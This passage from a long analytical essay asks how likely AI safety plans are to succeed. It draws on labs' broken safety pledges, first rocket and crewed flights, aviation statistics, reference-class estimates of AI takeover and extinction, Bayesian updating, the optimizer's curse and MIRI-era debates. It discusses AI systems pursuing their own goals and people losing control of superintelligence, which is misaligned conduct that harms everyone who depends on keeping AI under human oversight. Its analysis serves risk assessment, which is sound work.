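The reviewers graded each area against an absolute standard, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the autumn delays. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk from AI, and that several reviewers are prominent in the same cause. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which did not answer, objected that the method penalises companies like itself that publish their model weights and leave safety controls to the customer.

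A panel with other views might well have given higher grades. The larger problem for the pessimist is that the grades can't supply a base rate, because none of the nine plans has yet succeeded or failed at the task the panel had in mind. The reviewers were taking an inside view when they judged the plans inadequate. They may be right, and their judgment is a reason to discount the labs' confidence in themselves.

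### Labs that set out to be safer

Starting a careful lab out of distrust of the existing ones is itself a safety plan. Four well-known companies fit this description at least loosely.

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, before there was a comparable lab to improve on. One of its founders, Shane Legg, already regarded advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. OpenAI was founded in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. It began as a nonprofit so that it could work to benefit humanity without having to earn a return for investors, and added a profit-making arm in 2019.

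Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. He hoped to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In his later essay, he explains how this works. When someone turns down other companies and joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to tell those companies why, and he finds that the companies soon take more interest in the practice.

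Safe Superintelligence is the newest of the four. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, helped found it in June 2024, a month after OpenAI announced his departure. The founders said that the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure.

If failure means retreating from an early promise about safety, the three older labs have all failed. According to the Future of Life Institute, each of them gradually reversed a ban on military uses between 2024 and 2026, and each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause. The institute did not grade Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence and so gives outsiders little conduct to judge.

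The answer is nearly the opposite if success means being safer than the lab the founders meant to improve on. On the index's numerical scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0, DeepMind scores 2.01, OpenAI 2.28 and Anthropic 2.66, so each new lab scored higher than the one before. The differences are small, and they depend on the same seven reviewers.

Neither definition includes the labs' effect on the rest of the industry. Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since leading the field gives a company more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field. METR estimated this autumn, according to ABC News, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Every lab founded to make AI safer has also added a competitor. Judging whether the founders reduced the danger overall would require knowing how the industry would have developed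 without them.

### Rockets, spacecraft and airliners

Older technologies are useful for comparison because their outcomes are known. Between 2006 and 2025, eight American companies made their first attempt to put a rocket into orbit: SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra, Firefly, ABL, Relativity and Blue Origin. Only Blue Origin succeeded. At least five of the other seven reached orbit on a later flight, SpaceX on its fourth. All eight followed their plans at least as far as the launch pad, so the failures reflect bad execution or plans that did not work. Their failure rate of seven in eight is much worse than the failure rate for promises.

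Those rockets carried no people, so their builders could accept losing a few to learn from the failures. First flights with a crew have gone far better. Between 1961 and 2024, ten types of spacecraft carried people into orbit for the first time, and the crew survived on nine of them. The exception was Soyuz 1 in 1967, which crashed when its parachute failed, killing the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov. A stricter count would be two failures in ten, adding Boeing's Starliner, whose thrusters worked so poorly in 2024 that NASA brought the astronauts home in another craft.

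Both groups are first attempts at something hazardous, yet one has a failure rate of 88 percent and the other 10 or 20 percent. One reason is that engineers had usually flown the crewed spacecraft empty before they put anyone inside. Testing helped only if they acted on the results. The Soviet programme launched Komarov even though earlier Soyuz test flights had gone badly. A lab can likewise test weaker models before it builds a dangerous one, but the crewed flights are a good comparison only if those tests reveal how a much more capable model would behave.

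Commercial aviation is a favourite example of a safety effort that worked. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, which is about 39 times lower. These figures count deaths over billions of trips, so they measure whether the safety system works.

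But the airlines became this safe partly by investigating crashes and correcting what had caused them. If an AI safety plan has to work before the first catastrophe, the early years of flying may be a closer comparison than the recent ones. "Safety efforts that worked" is also a poor reference class, because choosing cases by their outcome fixes the success rate in advance, whether the cases are all successes or all broken promises. Aviation shows that people can make a dangerous technology very safe, but a planner can't use it to estimate how often such efforts succeed.

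### Reference classes for AI itself

Some forecasters set aside the safety plans and ask how often developments comparable to superhuman AI have ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* has the most extensive collection of these reference classes. The table gives his fifty-year estimates for the chance of human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. Each class contains several measures, so he reports a range and a weighted average.

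| Reference class | What he estimates | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Newly intelligent species | Share of resources it takes | almost 0–50% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 4.7–50% | 20% |
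| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Earlier major inventions | Chance of transforming society | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing everyone | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| AI systems so far | Forecast share of the economy | 34–69% | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |

Freitas-Groff puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on how he combines the classes. He estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources humans now control, with averages from 16 to 26 percent. He concludes that the risk is worth taking seriously but that most of the classes do not make doom more likely than not.

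He warns that the exercise is rough, and in the table the average for AI's share of the economy falls outside its own range. Several of the classes also have very little data behind them. Since no invention has ever wiped out humanity, the 3.9 percent for threatening inventions depends heavily on his starting assumption. The classes with plenty of data are poor comparisons, because a faulty car has little in common with an AI system that pursues its own goals. The highest extinction estimate comes from the effect of humans on other animals, so anyone who arrives at a high estimate this way is probably relying on that analogy.

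These figures also estimate the chance of catastrophe, whereas the pessimist is estimating the chance that a plan fails. A plan can fail without a catastrophe, because the danger was smaller than feared or because somebody else dealt with it. A lab could therefore believe, without contradicting itself, that its plan has a 90 percent chance of failing and that the chance of extinction is 4 percent. Freitas-Groff's classes bear on how badly the world needs a safety plan to work, while the records of promises and rockets bear on how often such plans succeed.

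### Few cases, and not independent ones

Most of the AI records show only whether labs keep to their plans. There is little evidence on execution beyond some of the White House indicators and Anthropic's own list of late or incomplete tests. There is no case that shows whether a plan for superhuman AI works.

Even an excellent count of kept promises could give only an upper limit on how many plans succeed. If labs kept 60 percent of their plans, at most 60 percent could succeed as intended, but the true figure might be 50 percent or zero. People fill this gap with predictions, and no past case can settle their disagreements. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers for a group of AI forecasters that this would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with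 China, since America's lead is much shorter than that. He does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align a superintelligence with high confidence.

The existing cases are also connected. Anthropic published the first framework of its type in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. According to GovAI, many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's. If the original design contains a mistake, most of the copies probably share it, and they will fail or succeed together. The labs also compete for the same customers and hire from one another, and two of the four labs founded for the sake of safety grew out of OpenAI.

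Four companies weakened or dropped their pause pledges, but the four retreats may provide little more evidence than one would. All four companies faced the same race, and some made their pledge depend on what their competitors did. When one such company gives way, the others have a reason to follow. Likewise, if Anthropic's delay leads its rivals to postpone their own training runs, a planner should not count each postponement as separate evidence that labs can restrain themselves.

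## Turning a failure rate into a probability for one plan

A planner who has collected several failure rates still has to decide which one applies to her plan. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The Victorian logician John Venn explained in *The Logic of Chance* that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another.

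### One plan in many classes

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only ten pay. Ten are boy scouts, nine of whom pay, and three are Canadians, two of whom pay. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 10 percent if he is treated as a scout and 33 percent if he is treated as a Canadian.

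These figures show that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If a few more people in the crowd had paid, the figures would no longer settle whether he did. The slip is still instructive, because the answer came from knowing how the groups overlap, which forecasters seldom know.

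The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Under his rule, we would use the scouts or the Canadians rather than the whole crowd, but the rule doesn't determine which of the two to use, since neither group contains the other. Narrowing the class also leaves less data. Roth and Tolbert point out that an insurer who looked for customers identical to Alice in every way would find none.

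A lab has the same trouble choosing a reference class for its safety plan. If it treats the plan as a promise by an AI company, the White House record suggests a failure rate of a little under half. If it treats the plan as a first attempt at dangerous engineering, it could compare it to the first orbital rockets, most of which failed, or to the first crewed spacecraft, most of which kept their crews alive. With so many classes available, someone who has already decided what to conclude will find one that supports it.

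The LessWrong user taw complained in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* that the same case can fit several reference classes that give different answers. In taw's example, climate scientists look trustworthy as members of mainstream science, much less so as members of a highly politicised science, and almost certainly wrong as predictors of doom. In the comments, Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis" and recommended examining the causes at work in the case itself. Another commenter replied that people are so bad at judging causes that even a fairly poor reference class is more reliable.

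A third commenter imagined meeting a bear and asked whether it was dangerous, given that most land mammals are harmless and most predators are not. Someone replied that most predators are tiny insects, so even that class would suggest the bear is harmless. People can see the mistake without statistics because they know what makes a bear dangerous. Choosing a class takes some understanding of what causes the outcome, so a pessimist can't ignore the details of her plan entirely, but she can at least choose her classes before she looks up their failure rates. As taw noted, the problem doesn't arise when people agree on the classes in advance, as they can for the costs of public projects.

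Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that changing one's theory of probability would not solve the problem either. Defining probability as a frequency requires choosing the class in which to measure it. Defining it as a physical tendency requires specifying the set-up that has the tendency, and defining it as the support that evidence gives to a claim requires specifying the evidence. Someone who treats probabilities as only her own degrees of belief can avoid the choice, but she has no standard for judging one number a better guide than another. Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On his view, the probability that John Smith will live to 61 is always conditional on something about him, such as his being a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis.

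Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, objects that this still does not settle the number, because two mortality tables may give different rates for consumptive Englishmen of 50. He thinks the reference class problem is not really a problem. In his account, every probability is the output of some prediction method, and a method is useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that its predictions add up to the number of events that occur. If a forecaster gives each of ten plans a 20 percent chance of success and two succeed, she was calibrated on those ten. On this view, people should pick a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

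That works for an insurer with thousands of customers. Roth and Tolbert prove that when two models disagree about many people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it. They regard the problem as unsolved for a single case, which allows no such check. Höltgen accepts that someone who makes only a few grave decisions can't expect to be calibrated, but he thinks a method's good record elsewhere is still some reason to trust it. A lab with one safety plan is in this position, so the most it can do is try several defensible reference classes and see how much the estimates differ.

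### When the class has four members

Suppose the planner settles on a class with four past plans, all of which failed. The observed success rate is zero, but four failures don't prove that success is impossible. She needs a *prior*, a statement of how likely she thought each possible success rate was before she saw any cases. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After s successes in n independent cases, it gives

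P(next plan succeeds) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in four cases, this is 1/6, or about 17 percent. The reasoning behind the formula is short. If the true success rate is θ, four independent plans all fail with probability (1 − θ)⁴. Weighting each possible θ by that probability and taking the average gives

∫θ(1 − θ)⁴dθ / ∫(1 − θ)⁴dθ = (1/30) / (1/5) = 1/6

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

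If the four plans had copied one another, so that one mistake made them all fail, they would count as a single case and the formula would give 1/3. The four companies that weakened or dropped their pause pledges were probably somewhere in between, since they shared a competitive race but made their own decisions. A common approximation treats n cases with correlation r as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, four cases count as 1.6 independent ones, and the estimate is about 28 percent.

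Copying makes the outlook better because the planner has learned less about the class, so her estimate stays closer to the 50 percent that the uniform prior gave her. This holds only if her own plan is not another copy. If it shares the design that made the other four fail, their failure is close to a direct test of her plan, and a 1/3 chance of success is far too high.

Both figures are also very uncertain. After four independent failures, there is a 95 percent probability that the class's success rate is below 45 percent, which rules out little. After one failure, that limit is 78 percent.

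The prior matters about as much as the data. Suppose a planner expects one success in ten and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen ten cases. After four independent failures, her estimate is 1/14, or 7 percent. If the four failures count as one, it is 1/11, or 9 percent. Both estimates are close to the 10 percent she started with, so her pessimism comes almost entirely from her prior.

### Borrowing from other classes

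A planner with four cases in one class and dozens in others doesn't have to choose between using the four alone and throwing everything together. *Partial pooling* starts from the average across classes and moves towards the record of her own class, and it moves further when that record is long. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the prompts given to language models, applies the standard formula to noisy test results:

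estimate = μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average rate across classes, y is the rate observed in her class, τ is how much the true rates differ between classes, and s is the standard error of y. The formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for a publisher's sales forecast, with b in place of ρ.

Suppose plans in comparable classes succeed 40 percent of the time on average, and the true rate for each class typically differs from this average by 20 percentage points. For a class of four plans, the standard error is about 24 points, so b, the weight on the class's observed success rate, is 0.4. Even if none of the four succeeded, the estimate falls only from 40 to 24 percent. If the class had forty plans and no successes, b would be 0.87 and the estimate would be 5 percent.

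Pooling lets a planner give weak evidence some weight without taking it at face value. It doesn't remove the reference class problem, since she still has to decide which classes to average. Including broken promises and exploding rockets will lower μ, and including crewed spaceflight will raise it. But pooling makes her choice explicit, and a colleague who disagrees can change μ or τ and see how much difference it makes.

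### What a favourable review is worth

The planner also knows things about her own plan. Bayes' rule describes how far they should move her from the base rate, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance of success with the chance of failure. A 10 percent chance of success is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how often it appears among successes divided by how often it appears among failures. Suppose expert reviewers pass 80 percent of the plans that eventually succeed and 40 percent of those that eventually fail. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 80/40, or 2. A pass therefore doubles the odds of success from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10 percent to 2/11, or about 18 percent.

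Counting plans gives the same result. Of 1,000 plans, 100 will succeed, and the reviewers pass 80 of them. The other 900 will fail, and the reviewers pass 360 of those. So the reviewers pass 440 plans, and 80 of those succeed. Although the reviewers are twice as likely to pass a good plan as a bad one, most of the plans they pass are bad, because bad plans outnumber good ones nine to one.

To get from 10 percent to even odds, she needs a likelihood ratio of 9. A review that passed 90 percent of the plans that would succeed would have to pass only 10 percent of those that would fail. In principle, several weaker reviews could also be enough. Four independent reviews with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 16, which gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64 percent. But reviewers in the same field who share assumptions tend to miss the same flaws, and when they do, the later reviews add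 little evidence.

A convincing plan can be weak evidence of success, because the people behind failed plans usually found theirs convincing too. If failed plans have been as convincing as successful ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of success stay at 1 to 9. A good argument raises those odds only to the extent that good arguments have been rarer among failed plans than among successful ones.

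She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If her base rate comes from plans that had all passed a review, it already accounts for her own plan passing a similar one.

Nobody has measured how often reviewers pass AI safety plans that later succeed, so the 80 and 40 percent are invented. Even if they were exact, the result would depend heavily on the base rate. The table applies the same favourable review to four ways of interpreting four failures.

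| How the planner reads four failures | Chance of success before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, having firmly expected one success in ten | 7% | 13% |
| Independent, with a uniform prior | 17% | 29% |
| Independent, pooled with other classes as above | 24% | 39% |
| Copies of one another, with a uniform prior | 33% | 50% |

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A lab usually considers several plans and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this leads the lab to overestimate the chosen plan on average, even if its estimates of the individual plans are unbiased. The chosen plan often looks best partly because the lab overrated it.

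Suppose the lab is choosing between two plans that each have a 20 percent chance of success. Its estimates are noisy, so it rates each plan at either 10 or 30 percent, with equal probability. These errors cancel out on average, but the lab will choose a plan rated at 30 percent whenever there is one, which happens three times out of four. The chosen plan's average rating is therefore 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10, or 25 percent, which is 5 points too high. With three equally good plans, it is 7.5 points too high.

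*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a general proof in a few lines. The plan the lab chooses is rated at least as high as the plan that is truly best, and its true value is no higher. So the lab overrates the chosen plan by at least as much as it overrates the best one. On average, it overrates the best plan by zero, so it must overrate the chosen plan by zero or more.

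The size of the bias depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. Smith and Winkler assumed that the options were equally good and that the estimates had independent, normally distributed errors. In that case, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, and 1.54 with ten.

If one option really is better than the others, the bias shrinks, because the best option is usually chosen on merit. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they gave an excess of 0.22 standard deviations. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation. The excess is that large even though the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time.

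Shared errors also reduce the bias that comes from picking the highest-rated plan. If a lab's plans all depend on the same overoptimistic guess about how well it can monitor its models, that guess raises every rating and gives no plan an advantage. The lab will still be too optimistic about all of them, but because of the guess rather than the selection.

The lab may still have picked the right plan. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is the estimate of how well the choice will turn out, not the choice itself. Choosing the highest-rated plan is still sensible when all the ratings are equally reliable.

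When some ratings are much noisier than others, the correction can change which option looks best. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks that box gets 45 coins instead of 50. A bold new safety plan may likewise look slightly better than a familiar one only because its rating is noisier.

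Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which lowers high estimates, especially the noisiest ones. Partial pooling does the same. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, which is hard to answer for AI plans. But a planner who has already adjusted a base rate by a sound likelihood ratio should not subtract more for the optimizer's curse, because she never accepted her optimistic first estimate uncorrected.

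### Whether AI has a usable class at all

All of these methods need a reference class, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is none for human extinction caused by AI. A reference class helps to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. They call the difference between extinction from AI and more predictable events "a matter of degree, not kind". Coin tosses fit this condition best. Car accidents are similar enough to one another that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent with the choice of data, which the insurer can tolerate. Political events, such as a country leaving the euro, are harder to estimate. Extinction from AI is harder still, and they think that past industrial revolutions and animal extinctions provide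 no information about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without a reference class or a well-tested theory, forecasters are guessing. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while experienced forecasters had a median of 0.38 percent. A track record can't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if a forecaster knew every true probability but never gave a number below 1 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts, scored by a standard method, to show that she does worse than someone who always reports the true probability.

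Agreement among forecasters doesn't solve this either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. AI researchers' answers to the same question had ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models learned from much the same writing, so their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion.

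The objection applies only partly to safety plans. There is a growing record of whether companies keep their promises, and failures are common enough for a few dozen finished cases to expose a bad forecaster. Whether a plan works on superhuman AI is the kind of question Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. No plan has been tried on such a system, so n is zero and the formula for the uniform prior gives 1/2 for every plan. A planner who started from one success in ten would say 1/10, and no observation so far favours either estimate.

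The planner still has to decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about governments, which have to justify restrictions to people who disagree with them, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary. A lab that refuses to estimate its plan's chance of success and goes ahead anyway is acting as if that chance were good enough.

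The lab may not need a precise figure to decide. Suppose it would switch plans only if its current one had less than a 5 percent chance of success. Every estimate in the table above is higher than that, so the lab can keep its plan without settling which estimate is right. If the threshold were 30 percent, the decision would depend on the prior and on how independent the past failures were, so the lab would know to investigate those. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends this approach for risks that nobody can quantify precisely, which is to ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures work across the plausible conditions.

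A pessimist with so little data should therefore give a wide range. She may reasonably think that her plan will probably fail, since nothing in the table is above 50 percent. But a little new evidence should change her estimate a lot. With a uniform prior and four independent failures, one success by a fifth plan would raise her estimate of the next plan's chance of success from 17 to 29 percent. To be 95 percent sure of failure from the record alone, with the same prior, she would need eighteen independent failures and no successes. Finding a fatal flaw in the plan could also make her that sure, but then she would be taking an inside view.

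## When a plan is different enough to set the failure rate aside

A planner can accept every failure in the record and still deny that the record applies to her plan. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2013 about his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI hoped to build what he called a Friendly AI, a system far more capable than people that would reliably act for their good.

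### Who counts as a predecessor

Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, had written that a small team working on Friendly AI should adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. In the LessWrong post *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai asked how any team could meet those standards. A Friendly AI design makes many philosophical assumptions that may become permanent once the system is running, yet philosophers have almost never agreed on the answer to an important question. Wei Dai was applying a rule from Yudkowsky, who had written that the outside view predicts better than the inside view when problems have similar causes, people are too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common.

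One reader objected that the record is biased, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Wei Dai replied that the problems that left philosophy generally had answers people could check by proof or experiment. The questions behind a Friendly AI did not seem checkable in that way.

Yudkowsky accepted the philosophers' record of failure but did not see them as "in my reference class one way or another", because they thought, talked and approached problems in ways he would never consider. Even one failure would make him nervous, though, if the philosopher Gary Drescher had solved the problem of free will just as Yudkowsky had, and had then spent decades using Yudkowsky's methods on another problem MIRI needed to solve, without success. So he was sorting cases by method instead of by subject, which left him with almost no cases to compare with his own.

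Wei Dai asked who besides Drescher belonged in the reference class. He suggested the people who first proposed utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a formal theory of prediction), all of whom missed problems that others found later. He also suggested himself, since he had independently reached some of Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory. He then asked whether, if Drescher was the only member, Yudkowsky would lose confidence on hearing that Drescher disagreed with him.

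If a plan is the only one of its kind, there is no failure rate from which to estimate its chances. If Yudkowsky's method really was new, the philosophers' failures were weak evidence about his chances, but he had no record of successes to use instead. He had to rely on his prior and whatever he could show about the method itself.

Wei Dai worried more that MIRI would solve a problem incorrectly and feel sure it was right than that it would waste its donors' money on a problem it could not solve. A team that knows it has failed can stop, as Shulman proposed, but a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded will turn the system on. Suppose a team has a 10 percent chance of finding the right answer, a 60 percent chance of knowing that it has failed, and a 30 percent chance of mistaking a wrong answer for the right one. It then has a 40 percent chance of feeling ready to go ahead, and in three-quarters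 of those cases it is wrong.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the task belonged with philosophy. He thought designers could aim for machines that pursue what people would want if they thought for longer, or that leave people in control, without first settling what is good. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, and he saw little reason to believe that all of them required solving a hard philosophical problem. He noticed that Wei Dai and Yudkowsky agreed that other people would probably fail and disagreed only about whether Yudkowsky would too. Christiano's own claim, that a plan could avoid the step where philosophers get stuck, is easier for other people to examine than a claim to think differently from everyone else.

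### MIRI's "medium probability" of success

The same year, Peter Hurford was comparing charities and asked in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* what this estimate was based on. Yudkowsky answered that, as far as he could see, nobody else was doing the work. He wrote that this "is not a well-tugged rope", meaning that one more person could make more difference than on a problem many people were already working on. The commenter Furcas replied that this was a reason to expect progress but not success, because MIRI had only one attempt and was racing people with an easier problem.

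When pressed, Yudkowsky said that the impossible can sometimes be done and that he did not know how to estimate the probability. He thought any principle that ruled out his project would also have ruled out Apple, Google and some of his own achievements, such as writing a hugely popular Harry Potter story and using it to recruit Mathematical Olympiad medallists. He objected to people who treat it as arrogant even to ask which members of a class might do better than the rest.

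Shulman thought such estimates were possible. He would start from statistics on start-ups, including how experienced founders do, and add the judgments of leading investors. He gave the young Apple a medium chance of doing quite well and between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. Google's founders committed heavily only after they had a commercially valuable algorithm. Yudkowsky had picked both companies after they succeeded. Founders who fail are overconfident too, and successful founders often fail at their next company, though their odds are somewhat better.

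Shulman did believe in exceptions. Before Facebook existed, he had judged from Mark Zuckerberg's record that Zuckerberg could expect to make at least $100 million as an entrepreneur. He also thought that a few facts about a young British political adviser, such as an Eton education and a first-class Oxford degree, cover most of the distance to becoming prime minister, measured in log odds. But he would not expect any particular adviser to reach the office. If the starting odds are one in ten million, evidence that multiplies them by 100,000 still leaves them at one in a hundred.

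Yudkowsky challenged Shulman to name the first thing he was sure MIRI could not do, so that MIRI could prove him wrong by doing it. Shulman named two advances in AI as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks. But he told Yudkowsky that "you make it before failing too", so he gave the challenge itself little weight.

They had a similar disagreement about a start-up called Quixey. Yudkowsky had expected it to fail, while an acquaintance, Michael Vassar, had predicted that its founder would succeed at anything he tried. Quixey got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, so he concluded that Vassar could recognise exceptional people in advance. Shulman had heard Vassar praise several other people and projects in the same way, and most of them had not done as well. Vassar's prediction about Quixey shows little about his judgment unless his wrong predictions are counted too.

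### Projects that only seemed unique

In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied how often managers overestimate how different their project is from others. They asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects in 34 organisations to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra rating point was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun. On the fitted line, a project rated 1 finished 6 percent under budget and a project rated 10 finished 38 percent over. The estimated risk of an extreme overrun (76 percent or more) rose from 1 percent at a rating of 1 to 37 percent at a rating of 10, although the published coefficients imply that the latter is closer to 30 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no clear link between the ratings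 and delays or benefits, for which they had less data.

In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues report comparing the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with 6,219 others and finding an earlier, similar project for each, in the same organisation or at least the same industry. One manager had given a 10 to installing a standard software package in the Czech Republic, although his company had already installed it in nearly 1,000 other places.

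Hardly anything is unique by such a loose standard of similarity, so the finding is better evidence about IT managers than about whether novel projects exist. It is also unclear whether seeing a project as unique led to overruns or the reverse. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, and a manager whose budget had doubled might well decide that the project had been unusual. The working paper concedes that the data can't exclude this, though the later article calls the bias the cause of the overruns. If managers did form their opinions afterwards, the ratings would not show what it means when a planner claims at the start of a project that it is different.

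Even a real difference may not matter to the outcome. Every railway has its own terrain and route, but *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) points out that railways still share the usual overruns and passenger shortfalls. A difference can also make things worse. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT did differ, because its costs were the riskiest.

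Flyvbjerg admits he once made the managers' mistake himself. A Swedish official asked him to estimate the cost risk of decommissioning the country's nuclear reactors, which no country had done to a planned fleet before. Flyvbjerg said he had no data and could not help. The official proposed using the overruns on roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, since decommissioning takes longer than building a road, almost nobody has experience with it, and it should therefore be no less risky. Sweden adopted the idea. A safety plan for superhuman AI is at least as new, so planners who reject an easier task as a comparison may still have to accept its failure rate as a minimum.

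### Forgetting who else has entered

A group can be better than average and still be ordinary among its competitors. Camerer and Lovallo tested this in a 1999 experiment, which Danková and Servátka describe and repeat in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019).

Each player has $10 and must decide, without seeing what the others choose, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, share $50. Entrants ranked below them lose their $10, and players who stay out keep theirs. In twelve rounds the ranking is random, and in another twelve it depends on how well the players do at puzzles or a quiz. They do not learn their ranks until the end. With capacity c and n entrants, where n is at least c, the entrants' combined profit in dollars is

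50 − 10(n − c)

Entrants as a group break even when there are five more of them than places. If ten people enter a market with room for four, they lose $10 between them.

Camerer and Lovallo found that more players entered when rank depended on skill, which lowered profits. The effect was strongest in sessions whose invitations had said that skill would affect earnings. Those invitations attracted people who thought they were good at quizzes, and the players seemed to forget that everyone else had come for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called *reference-group neglect*. As a group, these entrants lost money in the skill rounds. Their forecasts of how many people would enter helped rule out the possibility that they had underestimated the number of competitors.

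Founders of safety-minded AI labs could easily conclude that the failure rate doesn't apply to them because they worry about the risks more than most developers do. They may be right that they worry more, but a better comparison is with earlier founders who also worried, and whose labs have since retreated from some of their early promises.

But this evidence is fragile. Six of the eight original sessions had only male players. Danková and Servátka ran the game with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak signs of extra entry in the skill rounds. People who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often, largely because the women among them did worse on a quiz about sports and current events, and sensibly stayed out. A second experiment, based on adding numbers, found no effect of skill or of volunteering. Even in the original experiment, entrants who had not volunteered for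 a test of skill made money on average, so their extra entry was not obviously a mistake. A planner should check whether she has forgotten her real competitors, but these experiments don't establish that she probably has.

### What modesty can cost

Yudkowsky describes the opposite mistake in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he imagines an outsider who suspects that the Bank of Japan's policy is badly wrong. A modest person would look for reasons why the Bank might be right, such as an ageing population, the size of the national debt, or some subtlety that only professionals understand. Yudkowsky calls this *modest epistemology* and thinks it can lead people to abandon correct conclusions.

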